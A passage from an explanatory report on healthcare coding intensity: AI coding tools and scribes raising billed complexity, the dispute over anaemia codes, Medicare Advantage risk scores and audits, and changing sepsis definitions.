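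The trend continued. Federal inspectors found that hospitals billed Medicare for more and more high-severity stays from 2014 to 2019, and one multistate analysis estimated that inpatient upcoding cost $14.6 billion in 2019. A rise in complex coding is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it.

### The Blue Cross analysis of March 2026

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, tried to do this for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. They used commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. They kept only the DRGs that come in several severity tiers, and called an admission complex if its DRG included a CC or MCC. Then they compared the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex admissions had grown most with all the others.

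| Share of admissions coded as complex | Q2 2022 | Q4 2023 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| The other 90% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

A group of hospitals picked for fast growth will show fast growth, even if the differences between hospitals are pure luck. The smallest hospitals in the data had about 40 admissions per quarter, and at that size the complex share can easily move 8 points by chance. But the fast-growing group's share rose in ten of the eleven quarters after the first. Chance rarely produces such a steady rise, so something probably did change at many of these hospitals.

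Childbirth stood out among the complex cases, particularly for the code D62. For this part of the analysis, Wennberg and colleagues regrouped the hospitals by whether the share of maternity admissions with D62 had grown by more than 30%.

| Share of maternity admissions | Q2 2022 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Hospitals where D62 grew by more than 30%* | | |
| Anaemia code (D62) | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
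| *All other hospitals* | | |
| Anaemia code (D62) | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Blood transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Use of the anaemia code tripled in the first set of hospitals, while transfusions rose by 0.4 percentage points. Wennberg and colleagues call this "discordant care", meaning that recorded illness became more severe without a corresponding increase in treatment. They estimate that the extra anaemia codes cost the insurers $22 million over the study period. They also attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding without more care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says in its summary that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of inpatient spending.

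The larger estimates rest on weaker evidence than the anaemia figures. Wennberg and colleagues calculated what the 2024–2025 admissions would have cost with the 2022–2023 mix of complex and simple cases, and subtracted that from the actual cost. This removes the effect of rising prices, but it treats every additional complex admission as a change in coding. If some patients really were sicker, the estimate also includes the cost of their illness. The only treatment they checked was transfusion after childbirth, and the $22 million for anaemia is about 3% of the $663 million.

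### What the missing transfusions show

Hospitals object that most women with this kind of anaemia never need a transfusion. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the hospital finance managers' association says doctors often manage it with iron, medication or observation. Ericson adds that allowing the code only after a transfusion would contradict the official coding guidelines.

The insurers' own figures support the hospitals here. At hospitals where use of D62 barely grew, 7.9% of mothers had the code in 2022 and 1.1% had a transfusion. Even if every transfused woman had the code, only about 14% of the women with the code would have received blood. Most women with a D62 code therefore had no transfusion even before the supposed wave of AI coding, so the lack of a transfusion does little to show whether a particular woman's code is right.

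Transfusions are more informative about the whole group. If severe bleeding had become three times as common at the fast-growing hospitals, transfusions should have risen from 0.8% to about 2.5% of admissions, but they reached only 1.2%. So the women probably did not become three times as ill. Doctors either began to record mild anaemia they used to leave out, or began to record anaemia in women who did not have it.

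The 2022 rates suggest that hospitals had left some cases out. That year the fast-growing hospitals used D62 for 4.0% of mothers, about half as often as the others, although their transfusion rate was not much lower. Catching up would explain a rise to around 8%, but not the further rise to 12.3%, unless the other hospitals were also missing a third of their cases, which is possible.

Some of the hospitals' other explanations are less convincing. Ericson mentions that new safety measures may have made staff more alert to bleeding after birth, but such measures should have affected all hospitals, and most of the rise occurred in only some of them. She also suggests that giving drugs to make the uterus contract can be a sign that staff were treating the anaemia. But those drugs stop bleeding and don't raise a low red cell count, and staff often give them as a precaution.

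### An audit of one hospital system

One Blue Cross plan reviewed charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The share of the system's maternity admissions coded with D62 had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Auditors, helped by the plan's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases they reviewed met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

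This is the strongest evidence of inflated coding in the dispute. In the pneumonia table's terms, the code's positive predictive value was below 20%. If the reviewed cases were typical of the system's coded mothers in 2024, fewer than 4.7% of all its mothers had anaemia that met the criteria, and most of the rise in the coded rate from 2.9% to 23.5% came from women who did not meet them.

But Wennberg and colleagues report neither the number of charts nor the criteria. The insurer had a financial interest in the answer, and an extreme outlier can't represent ordinary hospitals. Ericson points out that doctors differ over when they feel comfortable diagnosing this anaemia, so many honest diagnoses could fail a strict threshold. Still, a very large number of the failed cases would have to pass under a different threshold to make 23.5% look reasonable.

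The audit may also have found codes that were correctly assigned but clinically wrong, because coders have to accept the provider's diagnosis. If software suggests anaemia and the doctor clicks to agree, the coder should enter D62. That record would pass a coding audit but might fail a clinical one.

### How strong the link to AI is

The March analysis had no direct data on which codes came from software, because a claim lists the diagnoses but not whether a coder, a doctor or a program first suggested them. The association looked instead at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose suppliers had. One such hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after its announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state. The association then searched nationwide for hospitals with the same pattern of growth. This step is nearly circular, since a hospital can be suspected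 of using AI because its coding has risen, and then be counted as evidence that AI raises coding.

The timing also counts against the insurers' argument. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant use of AI, and 2024–2025 as the period when early adopters deployed it. Yet in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, more than half of the rise in complex coding had happened by the last quarter of 2023. The complex share grew by about 1.2 percentage points per quarter up to then and about 1.1 afterwards. If AI had caused most of the growth, the growth would probably have sped up. Some of these hospitals may have bought the tools before 2024, but in that case 2022–2023 is not a clean baseline.

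Better evidence comes from the companies that sell the tools. Wennberg and colleagues list their advertising, in which one supplier promises hospitals five dollars for every dollar spent and reports $11.3 million a year in new revenue at a single client. Another describes a 4% increase in coding complexity. Companies exaggerate in advertisements, but these companies are promoting the same effect that insurers complain about, so the tools probably do raise recorded complexity. The advertisements don't show whether the additional codes are correct, though the suppliers maintain that they are. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports the suppliers' claim that their software corrects years of under-documentation.

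In September 2026 the association published a second estimate. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) estimates that more intensive inpatient coding cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, and that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions. These companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $10 per person for the two years. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia codes also rose, again without more transfusions.

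Like the low sodium of the pneumonia patient described earlier, many of these diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", according to the association, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), an online news report. This makes them easy for software to find. A human coder might overlook a sodium of 131 among hundreds of results, but a program compares every result with a threshold and drafts a query to the doctor whenever one crosses it. The rule against coding from a laboratory result alone remains in force, but it now depends on a busy doctor reading each query and sometimes refusing to confirm the diagnosis.

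The insurers' representatives are more cautious in interviews than the headlines are. Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute to coding intensity and that the tools are "playing a role". *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes his colleague Razia Hashmi, who allowed for some correct coding but thought upcoding more likely. Her view is reasonable, and the audit gives it some support, but the $942 million figure does not separate correct coding from upcoding.

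### What each side stands to gain

Insurers pay these claims, so they benefit if regulators and the public regard the new codes as upcoding. Their actuaries seem to believe the codes are upcoding. In a survey of 27 health plans, described by AJMC (2026), AI-enabled revenue optimization ranked as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027. Insurers object less to extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, where they raise insurers' own income.

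Hospitals receive the money, so they benefit if the same codes are accepted as better documentation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' allegations unsubstantiated and criticises the automated programs insurers use to reduce payments. It argues that patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Both trends are real, but ageing is a poor explanation for anaemia in new mothers.

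The hospital association cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients became sicker. But the index is the average weight of a hospital's DRGs, which depend on the codes, so it would also have risen if hospitals had treated the same patients and coded them more aggressively. The insurers make the opposite mistake when they attribute every shift towards complex DRGs to changes in coding.

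### AI scribes and the price of an office visit

AI scribes enter the process earlier than the coding tools, which search a record after clinicians have written it. Scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note, and some also suggest billing codes. Doctors like them for good reasons. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

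Scribes matter most for outpatient visits, where the CPT code depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. For a patient the practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, and each step up pays more. Suppose a man comes in about his blood pressure and also mentions a sore knee and poor sleep. The doctor adjusts one drug, examines the knee and talks about sleep for two minutes. If she types the note herself that evening, she may record only the blood pressure and bill 99213. The scribe's draft covers all three problems and may support 99214. Because she examined the knee, the higher code would be more accurate. Had she only nodded when he mentioned it, a draft listing "knee pain, assessed" would overstate her work.

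Trilliant Health, a data company, followed six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. It classified the two highest codes for each type of visit as high intensity.

| Health system | Known patients, high-intensity share, 2018 → 2024 | New patients, high-intensity share, 2018 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% → 67.2% | 51.3% → 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% → 52.7% | 42.9% → 57.6% |
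| C | 65.3% → 72.9% | 60.5% → 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% → 60.2% | 44.5% → 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% → 64.6% | 47.5% → 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% → 57.7% | 43.7% → 60.2% |

All six systems moved in the same direction, but the study has no comparison group, and scribes spread quickly only towards the end of the period. The rules for these codes also changed in 2021. Before then, the level depended heavily on how much history and physical examination the doctor documented; now it depends on decision-making or total time. An earlier Trilliant analysis, which did not select offices for scribe use, found that the share of visits billed as 99214 across American physician offices rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. This increase is almost as large as the one among established patients in systems A and C.

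The hospitals in Dafny's study responded to the same prices in the same way without conspiring, and hospitals that buy similar software under similar payment rules could do so too. Trilliant Health doubts that fraud explains the increase because unrelated health systems would have had to conspire, but fraud wouldn't require a conspiracy. AI scribes that draft notes slightly overstating patients' conditions, and doctors who rarely delete anything, would also be enough to explain the increase without fraud.

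*PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report on actual deployments from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology. According to this summary, level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits with known patients by 7% after a scribe was introduced, adding an average of $1,004 a month to each doctor's billing. That is about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 that one scribe company advertises. The agreement makes it more plausible that scribes raise billing by roughly this amount, but it does not show how much of the extra billing is for work that doctors had always done without charging for it.

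The institute blames payment rules more than software. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens (2026, *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*) that administrative uses of AI spread quickly because they are unregulated and make money for whoever adopts them. Clinical uses face more obstacles, and there is often no way to pay for them.

### Complete records and inflated ones

The share of patients with a code depends on three quantities that a claim does not contain. If π is the share of mothers who have anaemia, *s* is the code's sensitivity and *t* is its specificity, then the share of mothers with the code is

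*c* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *t*).

Claims show *c*, and many combinations of the other three give the same *c*. Each row of the following table produces exactly the rise from 4.0% to 12.3% that Wennberg and colleagues observed.

| Explanation | Mothers with anaemia | Sensitivity | Specificity | Coded mothers who have anaemia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete records | 12.3% throughout | 33% → 100% | 100% throughout | 100% |
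| Inflated records | 4.0% throughout | 100% throughout | 100% → 91.4% | 33% |
| More illness | 4.0% → 12.3% | 100% throughout | 100% throughout | 100% |

The transfusion figures make the last explanation unlikely, but they don't distinguish between the other two. The newly coded women would not need transfusions whether they were healthy or had mild anaemia that hospitals had previously overlooked. Hannah Neprash, a health economist quoted by HFMA, thinks the truth about AI coding in general is "probably somewhere in between", and for anaemia it could be almost anywhere in that range.

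To find out, researchers would need haemoglobin results and charts from a random sample of births before and after each hospital switched on its software. The people reviewing the charts should not know which births came after the switch. These methods are ordinary, and scribes could make the work easier because their time-stamped records of what doctor and patient said provide some of the evidence for a disputed visit. But insurers hold the claims and hospitals hold the charts, and neither has much reason to pay for a study that might favour the other.

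Even in a good study, the share of codes judged correct would depend on the haemoglobin threshold chosen. Researchers would also have to decide how to count diagnoses that are true but unimportant. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and that some of them make no difference to the patient's care. The anaemia diagnosis of the woman with a haemoglobin of 9.6 may well be one of these. It is correct by some definitions, but nobody treated the anaemia, and the code still moved her stay to a higher-paying tier.

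### A formal system that reads D62

A verified payment program would have assigned every caesarean with D62 and no MCC to the right DRG in both 2022 and 2025. The insurers complain that they got nothing for the money, even though the payments were correct.

A clinical program's guarantee, by contrast, would depend on why D62 became more common. Suppose a hospital's software orders iron tablets for every mother coded D62, and its designer proved in 2022 that at least 90% of the women who receive iron are anaemic. The proof must assume that at least 90% of women with the code have anaemia. If records became more complete, the assumption still holds and more women get the iron they need. If they became inflated as in the table, only a third of the coded women are anaemic by 2025, and the guarantee no longer holds. The software cannot detect this, because D62 is still a valid code and each record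 still passes its format checks.

The results differ for a rule that relies on the absence of the code, such as skipping the follow-up blood test for mothers without D62. Under the first explanation, this rule would have missed two thirds of the anaemic women in 2022 and none by 2025. Under the second, it would never have missed any. The tripling of the code doesn't make this rule more dangerous under either explanation. Whether D62 has become more reliable therefore depends on which mistakes a rule can tolerate.

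An alarm on the frequency of the code would have caught the change early, and any serious system should have one. But the designer would learn from it only that the old error rate no longer applies, and someone would then have to read charts to find the new one. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues requires a limit ε on the chance of error at each step, and a limit measured in 2022 would not have covered software the hospital bought in 2023.

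Basing decisions on a code can also change how hospitals use it. Use of D62 spread where hospitals had a reason to record it, and a program that tied a further benefit to the code, such as a longer insured stay, would give them another reason. Even a careful measurement of the code's accuracy before launch could therefore be out of date once the program began.

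## Medicare Advantage and diagnoses that set an insurer's payment

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer receives more money when someone adds a diagnosis to a member's record, whereas it pays more when a hospital adds one to a bill. Under this programme, the US government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare, where it pays doctors and hospitals directly. About 34.9 million people, or 55% of those eligible, had joined by 2025, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. The commission projects that insurers will receive $615 billion in 2026.

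Medicare pays an insurer a monthly amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Until 2000, Medicare adjusted payments for age, sex and a few similar facts, which explained only about 1% of the variation in individual spending. It now also adjusts payments for diagnoses, a method called risk adjustment.

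### How a risk score is calculated

According to a CMS (2024) report to Congress, each insurer bids the amount it would need to cover a member of average health, and CMS multiplies this base rate by each member's risk score. To find the score, software sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories. Only 115 of these categories, containing about one code in ten, affect payment. CMS leaves out symptoms, minor injuries and conditions such as osteoarthritis, where doctors have a lot of discretion over what to code.

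Each paying category has a weight. If a member has several forms of the same disease, only the most severe one counts, but the weights of unrelated diseases add up. Some pairs of diseases add an extra amount because they cost more together than separately, and members with five or more paying conditions get a further addition. The sum of all these weights and one for age and sex is the raw score *R*. With a base rate of *B*, the payment for 2027 is

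payment = *B* × (*R* / 1.079) × (1 − 0.059).

Dividing by 1.079 offsets the general growth of risk scores. The 5.9% cut is meant to compensate for insurers' more intensive coding. Both numbers come from CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), which also keeps the weights that CMS (2023) published for 2024.

The table shows what Medicare would pay an insurer for a hypothetical 77-year-old woman with diabetes, with and without a code for heart failure. She lives at home and does not receive Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The example uses a round base rate of $1,000 a month.

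| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75–79 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | – | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both | – | 0.112 |
| Raw score | 0.631 | 1.103 |
| Score after both adjustments | 0.550 | 0.962 |
| Monthly payment | $550 | $962 |

The heart failure code raises the payment by 75%, or about $4,940 a year. The amount a code adds also depends on the patient's other codes. Moderate (stage 3) kidney disease would add about $1,330 a year to the payment for this woman if she had only diabetes, but about $3,170 if she also had heart failure. An American insurer therefore has a good reason to record kidney disease, which coders in Alberta had little reason to do.

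Diabetes has the same weight with or without complications, which is medically odd. MedPAC explains that insurers had reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, so CMS made the weights equal. This removed the reward for coding complications without anyone having to determine which codes were right.

### The yearly reset

The insurer's payment for the woman in 2027 depends on the diagnoses that clinicians record in 2026. Heart failure usually lasts for life, but if nobody codes it that year, the insurer loses the $4,940. The code might be missing because she saw only an eye doctor, or because her family doctor put only diabetes on the claim. If someone codes her heart failure again in 2027, her score goes back up for 2028. If a program read the codes one year at a time, she would appear to have recovered and then relapsed.

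Insurers therefore try to have every chronic condition coded at least once a year. Doctors in traditional Medicare have much less reason to code these conditions, because their payment mostly depends on which procedures they perform. So a missing heart failure code is weaker evidence that a patient doesn't have heart failure in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage, although the code has the same official definition in both.

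MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS use two years of diagnoses. That would help with lifelong diseases, but it could carry over conditions that have ended, as happened when Pan and colleagues added older codes to the Alberta records.

### Codes added without treatment

Insurers can add diagnosis codes themselves through chart reviews, in which they pay staff to read the notes of past visits and look for diagnoses missing from the claims. A diagnosis may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a doctor treating heart failure but forgetting to list it, or a form having too few fields. In 2022, chart reviews found at least one condition for 12.0 million members. About 9.0 million of those conditions, or 27%, appeared in no other record of a visit or hospital stay that year. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023.

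Diagnoses also come from health risk assessments, in which a clinician asks about a member's health at a yearly wellness visit or on a home visit the insurer arranges. Of the 17.1 million conditions that assessments identified in 2022, 5.7 million appeared only in the assessments, with no sign that a doctor or hospital treated them that year. These conditions accounted for about $15 billion in payments to insurers in 2023. About a fifth of that money came from home visits and most of the rest from wellness visits, which people in traditional Medicare can also have.

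Suppose a nurse visits the 77-year-old and asks whether a doctor has ever mentioned heart failure. The patient says yes, thinking of a heart murmur from years ago. If the nurse records heart failure and nobody follows it up, the insurer may receive several thousand dollars for a disease the patient doesn't have. MedPAC warns that assessments sometimes rely on patients' own reports, and that the recorded conditions may be inaccurate or no longer active. But the same visit could find a woman with swollen legs and breathlessness who had not seen a doctor for a year. The assessment would be useful if someone arranged treatment.

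Chart reviews and assessments together accounted for about $34 billion, or about half of the extra coding in Medicare Advantage. This is less than the sum of their separate figures, presumably because some diagnoses came from both. Much of the rest comes through doctors. Some insurers send them a form listing suspected diagnoses and pay them for completing it or for each code they submit. An insurer might suspect diabetes because a member has a prescription for insulin. Other insurers own medical practices or pay them a percentage of the premium, so the practices also earn more when their patients' scores go up.

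Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched charts for codes to add but did not check the codes they had already submitted. In the terms of the pneumonia table, even with excellent reviewers, such a search can raise sensitivity but can't improve specificity, because it never removes a false code.

### How much higher the scores are

People who join private plans may be sicker or healthier than those who don't, so comparing the two groups' average scores doesn't isolate the effect of coding. Geruso and Layton (2020) addressed this problem in *Upcoding* by using county-level data. If private plans and traditional Medicare coded the same way, a county's average score would not change when residents moved to private plans, whether those residents were sick or healthy. If the average rises as more people join, the likely reason is that the plans record more diagnoses.

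Geruso and Layton found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's summary, scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second. Such a quick rise is unlikely to reflect worsening health. Geruso and Layton call the whole difference "upcoding", including any real diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have missed. Their result measures coding intensity and doesn't show what share of the extra codes were false.

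Each year, MedPAC compares scores in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare among people matched by age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the matched groups are equally healthy on average and attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. By this method, scores in Medicare Advantage were 17% higher than in traditional Medicare in 2023 and 14% higher in 2024. MedPAC projects that the difference will fall to 10% in 2026, mainly because CMS has phased in new categories and weights that drop or limit many of the diagnoses insurers coded most aggressively. The 5.9% cut reduces the difference to about 4%, which still costs Medicare $22 billion.

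MedPAC estimates that insurers will receive another $57 billion in 2026 because their members tend to need less care than their scores predict, even before insurers add any codes. People often combine the two amounts in public debate, but only the $22 billion concerns coding.

Insurers and their allies dispute these estimates. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, argues that MedPAC overstates coding intensity, ignores differences between the two programmes and leaves out most beneficiaries. It cites the Healthcare Leadership Council, which reported that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 while the programme stayed the same.

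Such a large change in an estimate is reason for some suspicion, but this complaint probably has little to do with coding. MedPAC's old and new methods for estimating the effect of coding gave similar results for 2007 to 2021, so most of the increase probably came from its estimate of how much less care members need. The complaint about missing beneficiaries also applies more to that estimate, which MedPAC bases on people who switched from traditional Medicare and then extends to everyone else.

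The alliance also complains that MedPAC does not capture the value of Medicare Advantage to its members. Members do get extra benefits, but researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center point out in a reply to the industry's campaign that MedPAC measures how much more Medicare pays for these people than it would if they were in the traditional programme. Better dental cover doesn't reduce that extra spending, though it can be a reason to accept it.

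MedPAC's projections have a mixed record. In 2025 it expected coding to raise that year's scores by 16%, but it now estimates 12%. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* reports that the leaders of CMS published their own, differing estimates early in 2026. MedPAC's most debatable assumption is that people who match on four characteristics are equally healthy, but when it tested additional characteristics, they made little difference. Recent studies using other methods and data produced slightly higher figures than MedPAC's, including 17.4% and 18.6% for 2021. The exact percentage is uncertain, but coding almost certainly raises scores.

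Coding also varies between insurers, and among the ten largest in 2024 it ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Because CMS cuts every insurer's scores by the same 5.9%, it underpays those that code cautiously and leaves those that code aggressively with a profit. MedPAC compares two hypothetical plans that cover identical people at identical cost. One codes enough extra diagnoses to raise its average score from 0.97 to 1.03 and can spend $52 a month per member on extra benefits, while the other can spend $15. Even a plan with the lower score and the top quality rating could spend only $49. An insurer that doesn't search for more diagnoses to code may therefore lose members to one that does.

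### Are the added conditions real, and do they matter?

This dispute resembles the one over anaemia codes, except that here insurers defend the added diagnoses as real illness, while critics call many of them false or irrelevant to care. MedPAC accepts that more thorough documentation and fraud both contribute to the added diagnoses, but says the available data often can't separate the causes.

MedPAC cites a 2025 study in which Oseran and colleagues used medical records and laboratory data to measure how common several conditions actually were. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. However, another study MedPAC cites found that in the data that determine payment, Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often.

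The figures could mean that insurers record kidney disease wrongly or that traditional Medicare misses it, though MedPAC treats them as a reason for concern about insurers' codes. If kidney disease is equally common in the two programmes, traditional Medicare misses at least 36% of cases if all the insurers' codes are right, and at least 36% of the insurers' codes are wrong if traditional Medicare catches every case. Both percentages are 1 − 1/1.56. Since the Alberta hospitals missed about 85% of kidney disease in 2022, it is quite plausible that American doctors with no reason to code it miss 36%.

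Researchers would have to link test results and codes for the same people to separate the explanations. For example, they could check whether members whose kidney disease appears only in a chart review or an assessment had blood or urine tests that stayed abnormal for at least three months, as the diagnosis requires. This would work less well for conditions that no simple test can confirm, such as angina (chest pain from the heart). The plans that coded most intensively reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. CMS stopped counting angina toward plans' payments because of such differences.

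A working paper by Meyers and colleagues, which MedPAC also describes, provides better evidence on whether the codes matter for care. Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, most of them in Florida, Texas and California. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. But the patients did not use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. If the practices had discovered a lot of untreated disease, their patients would probably have received at least some new prescriptions.

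This makes it unlikely that the new codes mostly represent illness that doctors found and then treated. The codes could still be accurate, because a patient already taking tablets for heart failure won't need more when someone finally codes it. The diagnoses found only in assessments are harder to defend. If 5.7 million conditions were serious enough to predict higher costs, many should have led to treatment within the year, although an assessment in December leaves little time for that. A missing claim is weaker evidence against chart reviews, since the notes they use come from visits at which the doctor may well have treated the condition.

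Much of the added coding therefore seems to have little effect on care. The share that is false is unknown and probably varies by condition and insurer.

### Overpayment when every code is correct

Medicare would overpay even if all the added diagnoses were real, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave conditions uncoded.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women of the same age in traditional Medicare, each costs $5,000 a year, and the 100 who have heart failure cost another $4,000 each. Their doctors code the condition for only 70 of the 100. The 930 women without a code cost an average of $5,129, because 30 of them have uncoded heart failure. The 70 with a code cost $9,000 each, so the weight for heart failure is worth the difference, $3,871.

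Now an insurer enrols 1,000 women exactly like these and correctly codes all 100 cases. Medicare pays it $5,129 for each woman and $3,871 for each code, a total of about $5,516,000. Their care costs $5,400,000. The insurer gains about $116,000 without submitting any false codes, because the basic amount already includes part of the cost of the 30 cases that doctors in traditional Medicare didn't record.

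Even if the software were verified and every code had a confirmed diagnosis behind it, the payments would still be wrong. They would match costs only if both programmes missed the same share of cases, and nobody can check that by inspecting a single record. The same problem can affect any model that learns from codes in one place and runs on codes from another.

### Audits and the rules for 2027

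CMS checks insurers' codes by asking for the medical records behind them. If the record does not support a diagnosis, the insurer must return the money it received for that diagnosis. Like coding audits of hospitals, these audits check only the documentation.

The audits have recovered very little. In 37 contracts audited for 2007, CMS recovered $13.7 million, or about $1,840 for each of the 7,437 members in the sample. Average overpayment rates were well over 10% in most of these contracts. Kaiser Health News later obtained preliminary results for 90 more audits, 71 of which showed net overpayments. CMS recovered money only for the 201 members it sampled per contract, even though the same errors were probably just as common among members it hadn't sampled.

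A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply the error rate in the sample to a larger part of the contract. The rule also rejected the fee-for-service adjuster, an allowance that insurers wanted. Insurers argued that some codes in traditional Medicare also lack support in the chart, and that if patients with such codes are cheaper to treat, they lower the weights. An insurer that had to return the money for every unsupported code would then be paid using weights that were too low for its real cases.

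The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its justification between the proposal and the final version. The court ruled only on procedure and did not resolve the statistical argument. CMS gave notice of an appeal but had not proposed a replacement by March 2026, so it is unclear how much money future audits can recover.

In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all contracts, and it selected 355 for 2019, up from 58 for 2018. For 2019, it samples only from the 10% of members whose scores it expects an audit to reduce most. This is a sensible way to find overpayments, but the results won't show how often codes are wrong across all members.

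From 2027, CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer has not linked to a record of a particular visit, except for members who have just switched insurers. It will no longer count diagnoses from telephone calls without video either. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on unlinked chart reviews but objected to the combined effect of the proposed changes on payments.

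The new rule deals with one of the weakest sources of codes, but insurers can still add a diagnosis from an old note if they link it to the visit, and assessments still count even if no treatment follows. CMS also kept the general cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum, although MedPAC calculates that offsetting the coding difference in 2026 would have required 9.3%. In a January fact sheet, CMS (2026) expected the underlying coding trend to raise insurers' risk scores by another 2.45% in 2027.

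## Sepsis under changing definitions, and a model that predicted it

Blood and urine tests could settle part of the dispute over kidney disease in Medicare Advantage, but no single test confirms sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors diagnose it from a combination of signs, each of which can have other causes. Blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, are usually negative in patients with sepsis. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, found a positive culture in only 17% of the patients who met their criteria for sepsis.

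### Definitions and codes on different schedules

Experts first agreed on a definition of sepsis in 1991, according to *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*. Sepsis meant an infection with a body-wide inflammatory response, and "severe sepsis" meant that organs had also begun to fail. Doctors recognised the inflammatory response by at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A 2001 revision, Sepsis-2, lengthened the list of signs but kept this structure. Someone with influenza, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100 could have sepsis under these definitions, although most such people recover at home.

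Sepsis-3 followed in 2016. It requires an infection with acute organ dysfunction, according to *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria*. Doctors measure the dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, and a rise of at least two points counts as acute dysfunction. Cases once called severe sepsis were now called sepsis, and the person with influenza no longer met the definition.

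The 74-year-old with pneumonia described earlier had a fever. If her pulse was also fast, she met the older definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, her doctor must decide whether her confusion and need for oxygen add up to two points, and whether an infection caused them. If the haze on her X-ray was fluid from a failing heart, she may have no infection and therefore no sepsis.

The codes and the definitions changed at different times. The American version of ICD-9 gained explicit codes for severe sepsis (995.92) and septic shock (785.52) only in 2002, according to *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*. In October 2015, American hospitals moved to ICD-10-CM, which has a code for sepsis with no organism named (A41.9) and another that coders add for severe sepsis (R65.20). Less than five months later, Sepsis-3 dropped the distinction between sepsis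 and severe sepsis. Coders have to follow the provider's statement, so the same patient can correctly receive different codes depending on whether the doctor uses Sepsis-2 or Sepsis-3.

American agencies also use different definitions. SEP-1, which CMS uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, still relies on the inflammatory signs, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts cases using its own definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied computable versions of all three definitions to the same 198,494 visits at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

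| Definition | Main use | What marks a case | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Suspected infection and a higher organ score | 5,832 (2.9%) |
| SEP-1 | Judging hospitals' care | At least two inflammatory signs with organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) |
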